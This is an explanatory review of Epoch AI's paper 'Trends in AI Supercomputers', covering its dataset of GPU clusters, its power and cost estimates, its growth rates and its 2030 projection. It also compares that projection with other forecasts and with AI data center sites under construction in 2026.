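# Epoch AI's "Trends in AI Supercomputers" and its projection for 2030

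## What the paper counts as an AI supercomputer, and how it measures one

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* is a study of the large computer installations that companies, governments and universities use to train and run artificial intelligence. Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim published it in April 2025 with Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the growth of AI, and later presented it at a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, a machine learning conference. Their dataset covers about 500 systems, most of which began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, while power needs and hardware cost doubled about every year. If these trends continued, the largest system in June 2030 would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts (GW) of power,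 about the output of nine nuclear reactors.

Most owners publish neither the power needs nor the price of their machines. For the 482 systems in a later version of the dataset, Epoch AI has 80 reported power figures and 28 reported costs. Nearly all the other power and cost figures are estimates, and the list of systems is far from complete. The reliability of the trends therefore depends on the rules used to select systems and estimate missing figures.

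Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* defines a supercomputer as a system of many processors that work together efficiently and reach a high level of performance. An AI supercomputer uses AI chips, such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPU, which do the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. A chip's speed in FLOP/s is the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second, which is about 10^15 for an H100 using 16-bit numbers. Developers use AI supercomputers for training, in which a model learns from data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers users.

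### What the existing lists left out

Before 2025, researchers tracked the growth of supercomputers using the Top500, a public ranking started in 1993. Participation is voluntary, and a cloud company gains little by interrupting paid work on a valuable machine to run the ranking's test. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions.

The test, LINPACK, is also a poor guide to AI performance. It measures how fast a computer solves linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Neural networks work well with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and chip designers have sped up arithmetic in these shorter formats far more than 64-bit arithmetic. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar LINPACK scores (5.6 × 10^17 and 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s), but only Eagle has AI chips, and it is almost seven times as fast at 8-bit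 arithmetic.

Firms such as SemiAnalysis and Omdia track AI hardware, but they sell the results to business customers, usually keep their methods private and do not study long-run trends. Epoch AI wanted a public record that others could check.

### One campus and one percent

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" counts a system if it has chips that can speed up AI work and if its theoretical performance was at least 1% of that of the largest known system when it came into use. This threshold rises as larger systems are built. It was below the equivalent of 1,000 H100s until August 2024, and had reached 2,000 by March 2025, when the largest known system was Colossus, a 200,000-chip installation that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, Tennessee. The criteria don't require that a system be used for AI, so Epoch AI later renamed the collection "GPU clusters", and it notes that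 many such clusters do work unrelated to AI.

Deciding where one system ends and the next begins was harder, and "Trends in AI Supercomputers" considers four options. Counting each building separately would split systems whose chips work together across several buildings. A fixed radius, such as 2 or 5 miles, was impractical because Epoch AI did not know exactly where most systems were. With no distance limit, a system would be whatever can train a large model. That definition is closest to what matters, but applying it requires network details that owners almost never publish. The paper instead counts each contiguous campus as one system. It includes systems whose internal network may be too slow for large training runs, since an owner can replace the network for roughly 10–20% of the system's total cost.

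China's Sunway OceanLight shows how loose the first test can be. It has about 108,000 processors, which made it the first system in the dataset with more than 100,000 AI chips, but they serve mainly as general-purpose processors (CPUs). "Trends in AI Supercomputers" treats them as a borderline case but counts them because they can handle 16-bit arithmetic and the system ranked in the world's top ten. Each processor has less than half the 16-bit speed of the chips in Summit, the American machine that led in 2019, so including OceanLight raises the chip count for 2021 and lowers the performance per chip.

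The campus rule fits worst when a company trains one model at several sites, as Google reportedly did with Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. Each campus then counts as a separate system, and their combined capacity isn't recorded. For example, *Data Centers 2026*, from the newsletter datacenterrichness, lists Google's clusters around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, as the top two AI sites, and each cluster includes several campuses. Epoch AI's newer database uses a looser rule that groups buildings within about 10 km of one another, whether or not a network connects them.

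### From web search to 57 systems

Epoch AI began with automated Google searches. For each 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025, it collected the top results for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", and it added searches by country and year. These searches produced more than 20,000 web pages, from which OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the names and chip counts of any systems. Merging repeats left about 2,500 candidates, which people checked by hand. Epoch also drew on the Top500, its own database of AI models and listings of chips for rent, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. Outsiders cannot check the Chinese search, because Epoch withholds the method and publishes the Chinese systems without names and with rounded figures. It does this to keep owners from taking the sources offline.

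The collection grew to 825 entries. From these the authors removed:

- 99 that did not qualify, 85 of them because they fell below the 1% bar
- 92 possible duplicates
- 36 that were not clearly on one campus
- 15 whose existence or details were too doubtful
- 113 planned systems that were not yet running

That leaves 470 systems, 389 of which came into use in 2019 or later. The paper bases its growth rates on only the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten by 16-bit performance when they started operating.

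Two conventions affect those 57 points. A system's start date is usually the first date on which a source confirms that it is running, which, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, is probably a few weeks to a few months late. Under Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), a cluster also gets a new entry when its performance rises by more than 20% or its owner replaces most of its chips. A site that doubles in size, as Colossus did between September 2024 and February 2025, therefore counts twice, so the 57 points cover fewer than 57 sites.

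### Power and cost, worked for Colossus

For about 85% of the systems the authors calculated peak power themselves:

power = chip power × number of chips × overhead × PUE

Chip power is the manufacturer's thermal design power, 700 watts for an H100. The overhead factor of 2.03 adds the power used by the CPUs, network switches and storage around the AI chips. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the power a facility takes in to the power that reaches the computing hardware; the rest goes to cooling and conversion losses. "Trends in AI Supercomputers" puts PUE at 1.10 for AI data centers in 2025, down from 1.22 in 2019.

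The 200,000 chips in Colossus draw 140 megawatts (MW) by themselves. Multiplying by the overhead factor gives an IT power of 284 MW, and multiplying that by PUE gives a facility power of about 312 MW, which "Trends in AI Supercomputers" rounds to 300 MW.

Epoch AI has since revised both factors, lowering the overhead and raising the PUE. Its later documentation gives the overhead as 1.82, citing the same NVIDIA server specifications, which reduces the estimate for Colossus to 280 MW. The earlier PUE of 1.10 is an average over time, but a facility has to be able to cool itself on the hottest day. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the newer database uses a default peak ratio of 1.2 for the giant cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators. With an overhead of 1.82 and a ratio of 1.4, Colossus would need about 357 MW. Changing the overhead factor barely affects the growth rate, because the factor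 is the same for every system, but it does change the starting level of the projection to 2030.

Epoch AI checked its power estimates against the figures that some owners report, and found a correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence that the formula ranks systems correctly and gets their relative power use about right. It is weaker evidence that the absolute values are right, because the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were a fifth too large. Individual systems provide a better check on the absolute values. For Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, Epoch AI lists both the calculated and reported power as 40 MW.

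The cost formula has the same shape:

cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

Multiplying the price of bare chips by 1.64 gives the price of complete servers, a factor of 1.23 adds the network between servers, and 0.85 applies a 15% bulk discount. Together, these factors multiply the chip price by about 1.71. The authors estimate that Colossus cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per installed chip, which implies about $20,000 for the chip alone. That chip price may be low. In a side calculation about the chips NVIDIA made for China, the authors assume an average of $25,000, which would put the cost of Colossus at $8.6 billion.

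All three factors are uncertain. The server factor is an average over three older generations of NVIDIA chips. Buyers negotiate discounts in private, and Oak Ridge apparently got close to 50% off the chips for Summit. Google does not sell its TPUs, so Epoch AI inferred a price from comparable NVIDIA products. The formula gives a cost of $967 million for Frontier, compared with a reported cost of $620 million in 2025 dollars.

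"Trends in AI Supercomputers" estimates that the true cost is within a factor of about 3 of its figure in 90% of cases. For Colossus, that range is a little over $2 billion to $22 billion. Random errors of this size partly cancel out in a trend fitted to dozens of systems, but the $200 billion projection is extrapolated from the cost of Colossus alone, so any error in that cost carries through to the projection.

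### Sixteen bits or eight

Performance is calculated by multiplying the advertised maximum per chip by the number of chips, though what a system achieves in practice also depends on its network and software. The result varies with the number format, because halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed of a recent chip. Developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training in the late 2010s and then began to move to 8-bit. "Trends in AI Supercomputers" applies the 1% test to the best speed in any of the three formats but fits its trends to 16-bit speed. An 8-bit measure would overstate the training speed of machines from the early 2020s, when few developers trained in that format, and a forecast that used the best format each time would assume that the formats will keep shrinking.

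The choice of precision can change a system's H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it. Frontier's chips run no faster at 8 bits than at 16, while an H100 doubles its speed, so Frontier equals 14,566 H100s in 16-bit terms and 7,283 in 8-bit terms. Both conversions give 200,000 for Colossus. "Trends in AI Supercomputers" uses the 16-bit conversion in its projection to 2030, while Epoch AI's dataset uses the 8-bit one. In its newer work, Epoch AI uses 8-bit terms throughout because it believes most frontier training now uses that format.

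### What the dataset misses

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" estimates that its dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of early 2025. It compares the dataset with public figures on chip production, company holdings, Chinese computing capacity and the largest training runs, and the share covered varies widely.

| Compared with | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 chips | 20–37% |
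| AMD MI300 chips | 18% |
| Google TPUs | under 4% |
| NVIDIA chips for the Chinese market | about 2% |
| Meta's H100s | 43% |
| Microsoft's H100s | 14–25% |
| Apple's H100s | none |
| 16-bit capacity in China | 10–20% |
| Systems behind the 25 largest training runs | about half |

NVIDIA and AMD sell to many customers and like to advertise big installations, while Google keeps its TPUs in its own data centers and has little reason to describe them. Missing its systems matters because Epoch's estimates put Google ahead of every other technology company in AI computing capacity, as reported in The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power*.

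Because the gaps are so uneven, "Trends in AI Supercomputers" does not compare companies or types of chip. Missing small systems would not change its growth rates, which are based only on the top ten systems, but a missing top-ten system would.

Epoch AI's later research, based on satellite images and permits, indicates that the paper missed some of the largest systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* names a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100s as the largest system in June 2024. But according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the first building at that Nebraska site was running in April 2024 with the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s, and a second raised the total to 88,000 in November. Epoch AI estimates that another Google site in Nebraska, Papillion, was the largest in August 2024 with the equivalent of 80,000, a few weeks before Colossus reached 100,000. All the Google chips in the paper's dataset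 are equivalent to roughly 25,000 H100s, less than the first Omaha building.

These newer figures are also estimates. Epoch AI infers the chips a site probably holds from its power capacity. For sites below the record, it expects to be within a factor of 1.5 on capacity and six months on the date 80% of the time. Omaha may therefore have started up after June 2024, but Papillion's lead over the Meta cluster that August is too large for such errors to explain. It is unknown whether Google ran either site as a single training system, but "Trends in AI Supercomputers" did not require proof of that for other owners' sites.

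Colossus is still the largest system in March 2025. The next largest in the later data is a Microsoft site with the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s, so the projection still starts from the right machine. The fitted growth rate is less certain. Adding the Google sites would raise the points for 2024 and steepen the line, unless Google also had large systems in 2019–2023 that would raise the earlier points. Epoch's newer database can't be used to check this because it mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024.

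## The growth rates and the 2030 extrapolation

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives growth rates as yearly multiples. To estimate them, it plots the 57 leading systems by start date on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth forms a straight line, and fits a line for each measure. The 90% intervals show how far each slope could differ given the scatter of the points.

| Measure | Growth per year | 90% interval |
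|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit) | 2.54x | 2.35–2.74 |
| Number of chips | 1.60x | 1.45–1.78 |
| Performance per chip | 1.60x | 1.49–1.71 |
| Hardware cost | 1.92x | 1.76–2.11 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.36x | 1.29–1.42 |
| Facility power | 1.95x | 1.77–2.15 |
| Energy efficiency (performance per watt) | 1.34x | 1.25–1.43 |

More chips and better chips contributed about equally to the growth in performance. Multiplying the growth in chip numbers by the growth in performance per chip gives 2.56, close to the fitted 2.54. Dividing performance growth by growth in energy efficiency gives 1.90 for power, against a fitted 1.95, and dividing it by growth in performance per dollar gives 1.87 for cost, against a fitted 1.92. Small gaps are expected because each measure has its own fitted line and some systems, such as Sunway OceanLight, have no power or cost figure.

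The close fit isn't independent evidence for the power trend, because "Trends in AI Supercomputers" calculates most of its power figures from the chips themselves. The efficiency rate therefore mostly reflects which chips owners bought. Efficiency rises each time a new generation arrives (NVIDIA's V100, then the A100, then the H100), while better cooling and power conversion add less than 5% a year.

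Power also grew faster than the number of chips, so each chip used about 22% more power each year, while its 16-bit performance rose by 60% a year. Performance rose by only 38% a year for AI chips in general, probably because the leading systems use the newest and best chips.

All these rates describe a single six-year period. "Trends in AI Supercomputers" excludes several large systems from 2017 and 2018 that lie well above the fitted performance line, because its search for pre-2019 systems was too thin. According to the paper, including earlier systems would probably lower the growth rate for chip numbers.

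### From machines to training runs

The computation used to train the largest models grew by 4.2x a year between 2018 and 2024, faster than the performance of the machines, according to an earlier Epoch AI analysis that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites. Training computation could grow faster because it also depends on how long a run lasts, and the largest runs lengthened by about 1.4x a year.

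With the headline figure of 2.54x for performance growth, the two rates multiply to only 3.6x, the bottom of the 90% interval for growth in training compute (3.6–4.9). "Trends in AI Supercomputers" gets 4.2x by counting only company-owned systems and using each chip's fastest number format, which raises performance growth to 3.0x. The first choice is reasonable, because companies run nearly all the large training runs. The second assumes that developers adopted 8-bit arithmetic as soon as chips offered it, which they mostly did not.

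"Trends in AI Supercomputers" also makes a more direct comparison, estimating the performance each of the largest training runs needed by dividing its computation by its duration and assuming that the chips achieved 40% of their advertised speed. This requirement grew by 3.4x a year, while the performance of the leading company systems grew by 3.0x. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), but that is weak evidence that the rates are equal. A gap of that size, if real, would compound to a factor of almost 2 in five years. The requirement could grow faster than the systems because, throughout the period, the largest company systems had about ten times the performance that the largest runs needed.

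Training runs can't keep lengthening at this rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* calculates that they would last 16 months by 2030. Earlier Epoch AI work put the useful limit at 14–15 months, because a developer who starts later with better chips and algorithms can finish at the same time with a better model. If runs stop getting longer, either the machines' computing power must grow 4–5x a year or growth in training compute must slow. The 2030 projection continues the machine trends without modeling either case.

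### Five steps from Colossus

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" projects forward from Colossus as of March 2025, multiplying each of its figures by the corresponding annual growth rate once for each year. The authors round the results heavily to avoid suggesting precision.

| Date | 16-bit FLOP/s | H100-equivalents | Chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (Colossus) | 2 × 10^20 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
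| June 2026 | 5 × 10^20 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2027 | 1 × 10^21 | 1 million | 500,000 | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| June 2028 | 3 × 10^21 | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| June 2029 | 8 × 10^21 | 8 million | 1.3 million | 5 GW | $100 billion |
| June 2030 | 2 × 10^22 | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

The table has five yearly steps for the five and a quarter years between March 2025 and June 2030, so its first step covers 15 months but includes only 12 months of growth. Adding the missing three months would give about 2.4 million chips, 10 GW and $215 billion. The correction is small, and rounding already makes up part of it. Five steps at 1.92x take $7 billion to about $183 billion, which the table shows as $200 billion.

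Each chip in the 2030 row is a future chip with ten times the H100's 16-bit performance, the result of 1.6x growth a year for five years. The projected 2 million chips would therefore match the 16-bit performance of 20 million H100s.

Dividing the other columns by the chip count shows that such a chip would need about 4.5 kW, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, compared with 1.5 kW at Colossus. Its share of the hardware would cost $100,000, up from $35,000. But power and cost per unit of performance would both fall by about 70%.

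### What other growth rates would give

Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim call their approach "simplistic" and suitable only for rough estimates. They publish no ranges for 2030. Except for the first row, the figures below come from repeating their method with other growth rates from the same paper, applying each rate five times starting from Colossus.

| Growth rates used | Power | Chips | Hardware cost |
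|---|---|---|---|
| Published projection | 9 GW | 2 million | $200 billion |
| Low ends of the 90% intervals | 5 GW | 1.3 million | $120 billion |
| High ends of the 90% intervals | 14 GW | 3.6 million | $290 billion |
| Company systems only | 14 GW | 4 million | $260 billion |
| All systems, ranked by their fastest format | 5 GW | 1.3 million | $120 billion |
| Company systems, ranked by 8-bit speed | 34 GW | 9 million | $550 billion |

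The company-only rates (2.16x for power, 1.82x for chips and 2.06x for cost) are arguably the better choice, because Colossus is company-owned and the largest system of 2030 very probably will be too. The rates in the published projection are lower because they include government machines, which have grown more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that company rates would give higher values.

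The number format affects the growth rate for power only because it determines which systems count as the top ten. Ranking by the fastest format selects a somewhat different set of machines, whose power grew by only 1.78x a year. The 8-bit company figures are the least reliable in the table because that trend starts in July 2021 and covers less than four years of very rapid expansion. Extending it to 2030 is more useful for illustrating the method's sensitivity than for forecasting.

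The 90% intervals are also narrower than the real uncertainty. They account for scatter among the systems in the dataset, but not for errors from missing systems or any change in the trend after March 2025.

### The choice of starting point

The growth rates describe the top ten systems, but the projection starts from the single largest one, and the record rises in jumps. Summit led in both June 2019 and June 2020, and Frontier in both June 2022 and June 2023. By the paper's figures, the record rose sevenfold in the five years from June 2019 to June 2024, and then eightfold in the nine months to March 2025. Over the whole period from Summit to Colossus it grew about 57-fold, or 2.0x a year, well below the fitted 2.54x. (One footnote in the paper gives Summit ten times its actual performance, which would make the growth look far slower. The table has the right value.)

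Continuing from Colossus at the record's own pace would give about 4.6 GW, 1.1 million chips and $150 billion in 2030.

Starting from an earlier record makes a larger difference. In June 2024 the largest system in the dataset was Meta's cluster, with about 25,000 chips, 40 MW and $900 million of hardware. Six years of growth at the published rates would take it to 400,000 chips, 2.2 GW and $45 billion by June 2030. Moving the start by nine months changes the projected power by a factor of four, more than the full width of the 90% interval. A forecaster in 2024 would probably have projected even less, since rates fitted without Colossus would have been lower.

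There are still good reasons to start from Colossus. The projection from Meta's cluster gives less than 70 MW for March 2025, when a 300 MW machine was already running. Epoch AI's later data shows a Microsoft site three-quarters as large as Colossus at that date, so Colossus was not an outlier. The jump was also probably smaller than it looks. Epoch AI now estimates that Google's Omaha site already had the equivalent of 40,000 H100s by June 2024, which would mean the record rose about fivefold in the next nine months.

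If the jump means that companies permanently raised their spending, growth at the old rate from the new level is a reasonable guess for 2030. If they only built early what the trend would have brought a year or two later, growth should slow over the next few years, and 9 GW is too high. The data end in March 2025, which is too early to tell which explanation is right.

Errors in the figures for Colossus also affect the 2030 projection. Epoch AI's revised 280 MW would lower the 2030 power figure to 7.9 GW, while the 357 MW implied by its newer cooling allowance would raise it to 10 GW. The cost is much less certain. The paper's $7 billion estimate for Colossus could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, which gives a 2030 range of roughly $60 billion to $580 billion, far wider than the range from the growth rates.

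### Other forecasts for 2030

Most other forecasts start from training runs and work out how much power the largest one will need. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, from 2024, starts with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s with a peak power demand of 27 MW. If training compute kept growing at about 4x a year, the largest run of 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. Three changes would reduce the power it needs: chips would become 4 times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double the work done per watt, and runs would last 3 times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so it would rise only about 200-fold, to 6 GW.

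Pilz and Heim also worked on a 2025 report for RAND, an American policy research organization. As quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, the report estimated that training might require up to 1 GW at a single site in 2028 and 8 GW in 2030. The 2030 figure is close to the 9 GW in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, but the 2028 figure is half of what that later paper projects. The RAND figures imply growth of 2.8x a year between 2028 and 2030.

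The most detailed alternative is EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI researchers prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that does research for the energy sector. It forecasts that the largest training run in 2030 will need 4–16 GW, using this formula:

power growth = training compute growth ÷ (run length growth × efficiency growth)

The researchers drew thousands of random combinations of growth rates for training compute, efficiency and run length. For training compute, they used the historical rate of 4.2x a year and its uncertainty interval. They assumed that efficiency would improve by 33–52% a year, where the upper figure includes a switch to 8-bit training, and that runs would lengthen by only 10–20% a year. The median result was power growth of 2.6x a year, with 80% of the results between 2.2x and 2.9x.

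That is faster than the historical 2.2x for training runs, mainly because of the assumption that runs will stop getting longer. Many already exceed 100 days, and developers are under pressure to release new models every few months. Training compute can then keep growing only if each day's computation increases, which takes a bigger machine. EPRI acknowledges that developers might instead accept slower growth in training compute. For that case, it also shows a continuation of the 2.2x trend, which leads to the bottom of its range. It also compares the 1.95x rate for supercomputers and finds it somewhat lower still.

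The 9 GW projection falls near the middle of EPRI's range, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because EPRI assumes faster growth from a lower starting point. EPRI's trend line stood at roughly 80–100 MW in early 2025, well below the 150 MW cluster on which xAI trained Grok 3, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* starts from Colossus at 300 MW. Applying the paper's growth rate to EPRI's starting point would give less than 3 GW in 2030, and applying EPRI's median rate to Colossus would give 36 GW.

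The forecasts also predict different quantities. A training run can use part of a campus or several campuses at once, so a 9 GW run would not require a single 9 GW site. A site that large might also use much of its capacity to serve users.

These forecasts are also not independent of one another. Epoch AI's researchers and data contributed to the 6 GW estimate, the EPRI range and the supercomputer study, and two of the supercomputer study's authors wrote the RAND report with a colleague. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, forecast a similar scale in October 2024, concluding that staying at the frontier of AI would probably require five-gigawatt clusters within five years. It also based its forecast on the growth of training compute, which it put at about 5x a year. If that growth slows, all the forecasts based on it will be too high.

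## Chips, money and power: the projection against what is being built

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* concludes that the chips and money for the 2030 machine would probably be available. It predicts that power will run short first, which would push companies to spread training over several sites. By the end of November 2026, the largest site was about a year ahead of the paper's table. Power has been hard to get, but companies have mostly responded by building their own gas plants, and training across several campuses is still uncommon.

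### Chips

To judge whether 2 million chips is realistic, "Trends in AI Supercomputers" starts from NVIDIA's recent output, which it estimates at 2 million to 4.5 million chips a year. If output grows 1.3x to 2x a year, a range from earlier Epoch AI work, it would reach between 7.4 million and 144 million chips a year in 2030. The machine would then need 27% of a year's output at the low end and about 1% at the high end.

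Output has since grown at close to the upper rate. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI data, reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022. Performance per chip has grown 1.6x a year, so the number of chips has grown roughly 2x a year.

Epoch AI also estimates that chip makers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about as much computing capacity as the projected 2030 machine alone would have. But if the world's stock only doubled each year after that, it would pass 450 million H100-equivalents by mid-2030, and the machine would make up about 4% of that. A share of that size would not be unusual, since the largest site in March 2026 already held about 3% of all the capacity sold through 2025.

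### Money

The $200 billion covers only hardware. At the paper's figure of $10 billion per gigawatt, the buildings and their power and cooling equipment would add $90 billion for 9 GW, bringing the total to $290 billion. Epoch AI's newer cost model gives a similar total of $270 billion, based on about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power for a finished data center.

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" cited Microsoft's plan to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, Amazon's plan to spend more than $100 billion, and Stargate as evidence that such sums were within reach. Stargate is a program led by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to spend up to $500 billion on data centers over four years. Stargate is weak evidence for a single $290 billion campus because the money goes to many sites. Epoch AI tracks Stargate projects in Texas, New Mexico, Michigan, Wisconsin, Ohio and the United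 Arab Emirates. The largest by planned power, in New Mexico, would cost about $67 billion under Epoch's cost model.

Company spending in 2026 is better evidence. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the full year, including $220 billion by Amazon. A $290 billion campus built over three years would cost an average of about $97 billion a year, less than half of Amazon's 2026 budget.

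It is less clear that spending can keep rising. Epoch AI found that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle had grown by about 70% a year since 2023, while their operating cash had grown by 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash in about the third quarter of 2026. In *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 王 (2026) reported that free cash flow (operating cash minus capital spending) in that quarter was about −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Google's parent, Alphabet, and −$2.1 billion at Meta. Microsoft had a surplus of $18.6 billion, so the four together were about $26 billion short. AI spending doesn't account for all of that shortfall, since Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine.

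The companies can cover such gaps for now. Five of them had raised $255 billion from stock and bond investors by June, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026), and Meta still held $82 billion in cash and securities in October. In an August case study of the AI developer Anthropic, listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, Campbell Hutcheson concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Microsoft did cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, but it did so because outside suppliers were late in delivering data center capacity.

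Investors have become more cautious, though. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% after its October results, their largest one-day fall ever. Phillips (2026) argues in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that the boom now depends on capital markets' willingness to fund it. The rating agency S&P expects the largest spenders' cash flow to recover only by 2029, and a company building the projected machine would have to pay for much of it before then.

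### Power

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" describes a 2 GW system in 2028 as likely feasible. It expects a 9 GW system in 2030 to face severe trouble with permits and equipment, and possibly local opposition. All three problems have appeared at much smaller sites.

The waiting list for gas turbines runs into the early 2030s, according to neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, and a new transmission line takes about a decade. The article also says that the utility AEP Ohio had to pause new data center connections, which threatened Meta's Prometheus site. Meta got approval for a 400 MW gas plant beside the site and later raised the planned size to 700 MW. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data center operators, found that the largest projects proposed in the first half of the year would generate all their own power.

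On-site power avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it requires its own permits. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that a Reuters investigation found SpaceX lacked federal air permits for more than 50 gas turbines that supply its Colossus 1 and 2 sites. Colossus 2 has still become the largest site that Epoch AI tracks.

Public opposition has also grown. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71% of American adults opposed AI data centers in their area. *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers* (Occhino, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centers in 37 of 38 local ballot contests in November. Companies can sometimes get around a local ban. Brownsville, Texas, released land from its city limits at SpaceX's request, and the neighboring city of Starbase, which grew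 up around the company's launch site, annexed it. SpaceX's planned data center there is therefore exempt from the 90-day moratorium Brownsville later adopted.

Decentralized training would also ease the problem. Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange updates to it, so they normally sit close together on a fast network. In decentralized training, each campus works on its own share of the data, and the campuses combine their updates over long-distance fiber. A company could then use several 2 GW power connections instead of one 9 GW connection, but the slower links between sites make it harder to train efficiently.

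Epoch AI still described networks of several campuses as uncommon in June 2026, and said they had been demonstrated only at sizes below those of the largest clusters. Early cases include Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5. Developers do use many sites at once, but they can do so without linking them. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon campuses in Indiana and Mississippi and both Colossus sites, and can train different models or serve users at each.

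### How Epoch AI measures sites from above

Epoch AI estimates the power of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Epoch's researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate the capacity of each from manufacturers' specifications:

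IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. When Epoch knows the number and type of chips, it calculates IT power from them, which is more reliable.

At Google's Omaha site, the method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for one building, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But Epoch once wrongly estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook one type of cooler for another. Epoch now expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The database includes planned sites only if construction has started and completion is reasonably likely, so it rarely extends more than two or three years ahead. As of December 3, 2026, it covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, but Epoch looks for the largest sites first.

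### The table against real sites

Epoch's rankings give IT power, while the paper's projection uses facility power, so the last column below converts the rankings' figures to facility power. It uses Epoch's default peak PUE, which is 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta and 1.4 for the others.

| Site | Stage | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Operating | 1,246 MW | 1.7 GW |
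| New Carlisle (Amazon) | Operating | 1,037 MW | 1.2 GW |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | Operating | 824 MW | 1.2 GW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | Full size planned for 2028 | 2,263 MW | 2.7 GW |
| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle) | Full size planned for 2028 | 1,750 MW | 2.5 GW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | Full size planned for 2028 | 1,925 MW | 2.3 GW |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Full size planned for 2027 | 1,531 MW | 2.1 GW |
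| Hyperion (Meta) | Full size planned for 2028 | 1,632 MW | 2.0 GW |

The operating figures are Epoch AI's from the end of November 2026. The planned sizes come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). On November 6, that ranking still had New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. The 300 MW increase at Colossus 2 in less than a month may come from new equipment, a revised estimate or both.

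"Trends in AI Supercomputers" projected 600 MW for June 2026, 1 GW for June 2027 and 2 GW for June 2028. On that trend, 1.7 GW, the current estimate for Colossus 2, would be reached only in early 2028. Even if Epoch's estimate is too high by a factor of 1.4, Colossus 2 has about 1.2 GW, more than the projection for June 2027. The 2 GW projected for June 2028 also looks likely, since any one of several sites under construction could reach it.

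Computing capacity is also ahead of the projection. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, while the paper projected 500,000 for June 2026 and 1 million for June 2027. Epoch's figure is in 8-bit terms and the paper's table is in 16-bit terms, but for most recent chips the two give about the same count, so the difference in precision explains little of the lead.

Epoch AI reported in June that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by 3.3x a year. That is faster than the 2.54x in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, but the new rate is based on only ten record-setting points. When Epoch varied the data at random within its error margins, the rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x, so the old trend may still hold. According to Epoch AI, the record for power has doubled every ten months, which is about 2.3x a year, compared with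 1.95x in the paper.

In June, Epoch forecast uneven growth. It expected Colossus 2 to take the lead in July with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, and no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Growth would then return to trend, with the equivalent of 3.5 million H100s at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Hyperion in January 2028.

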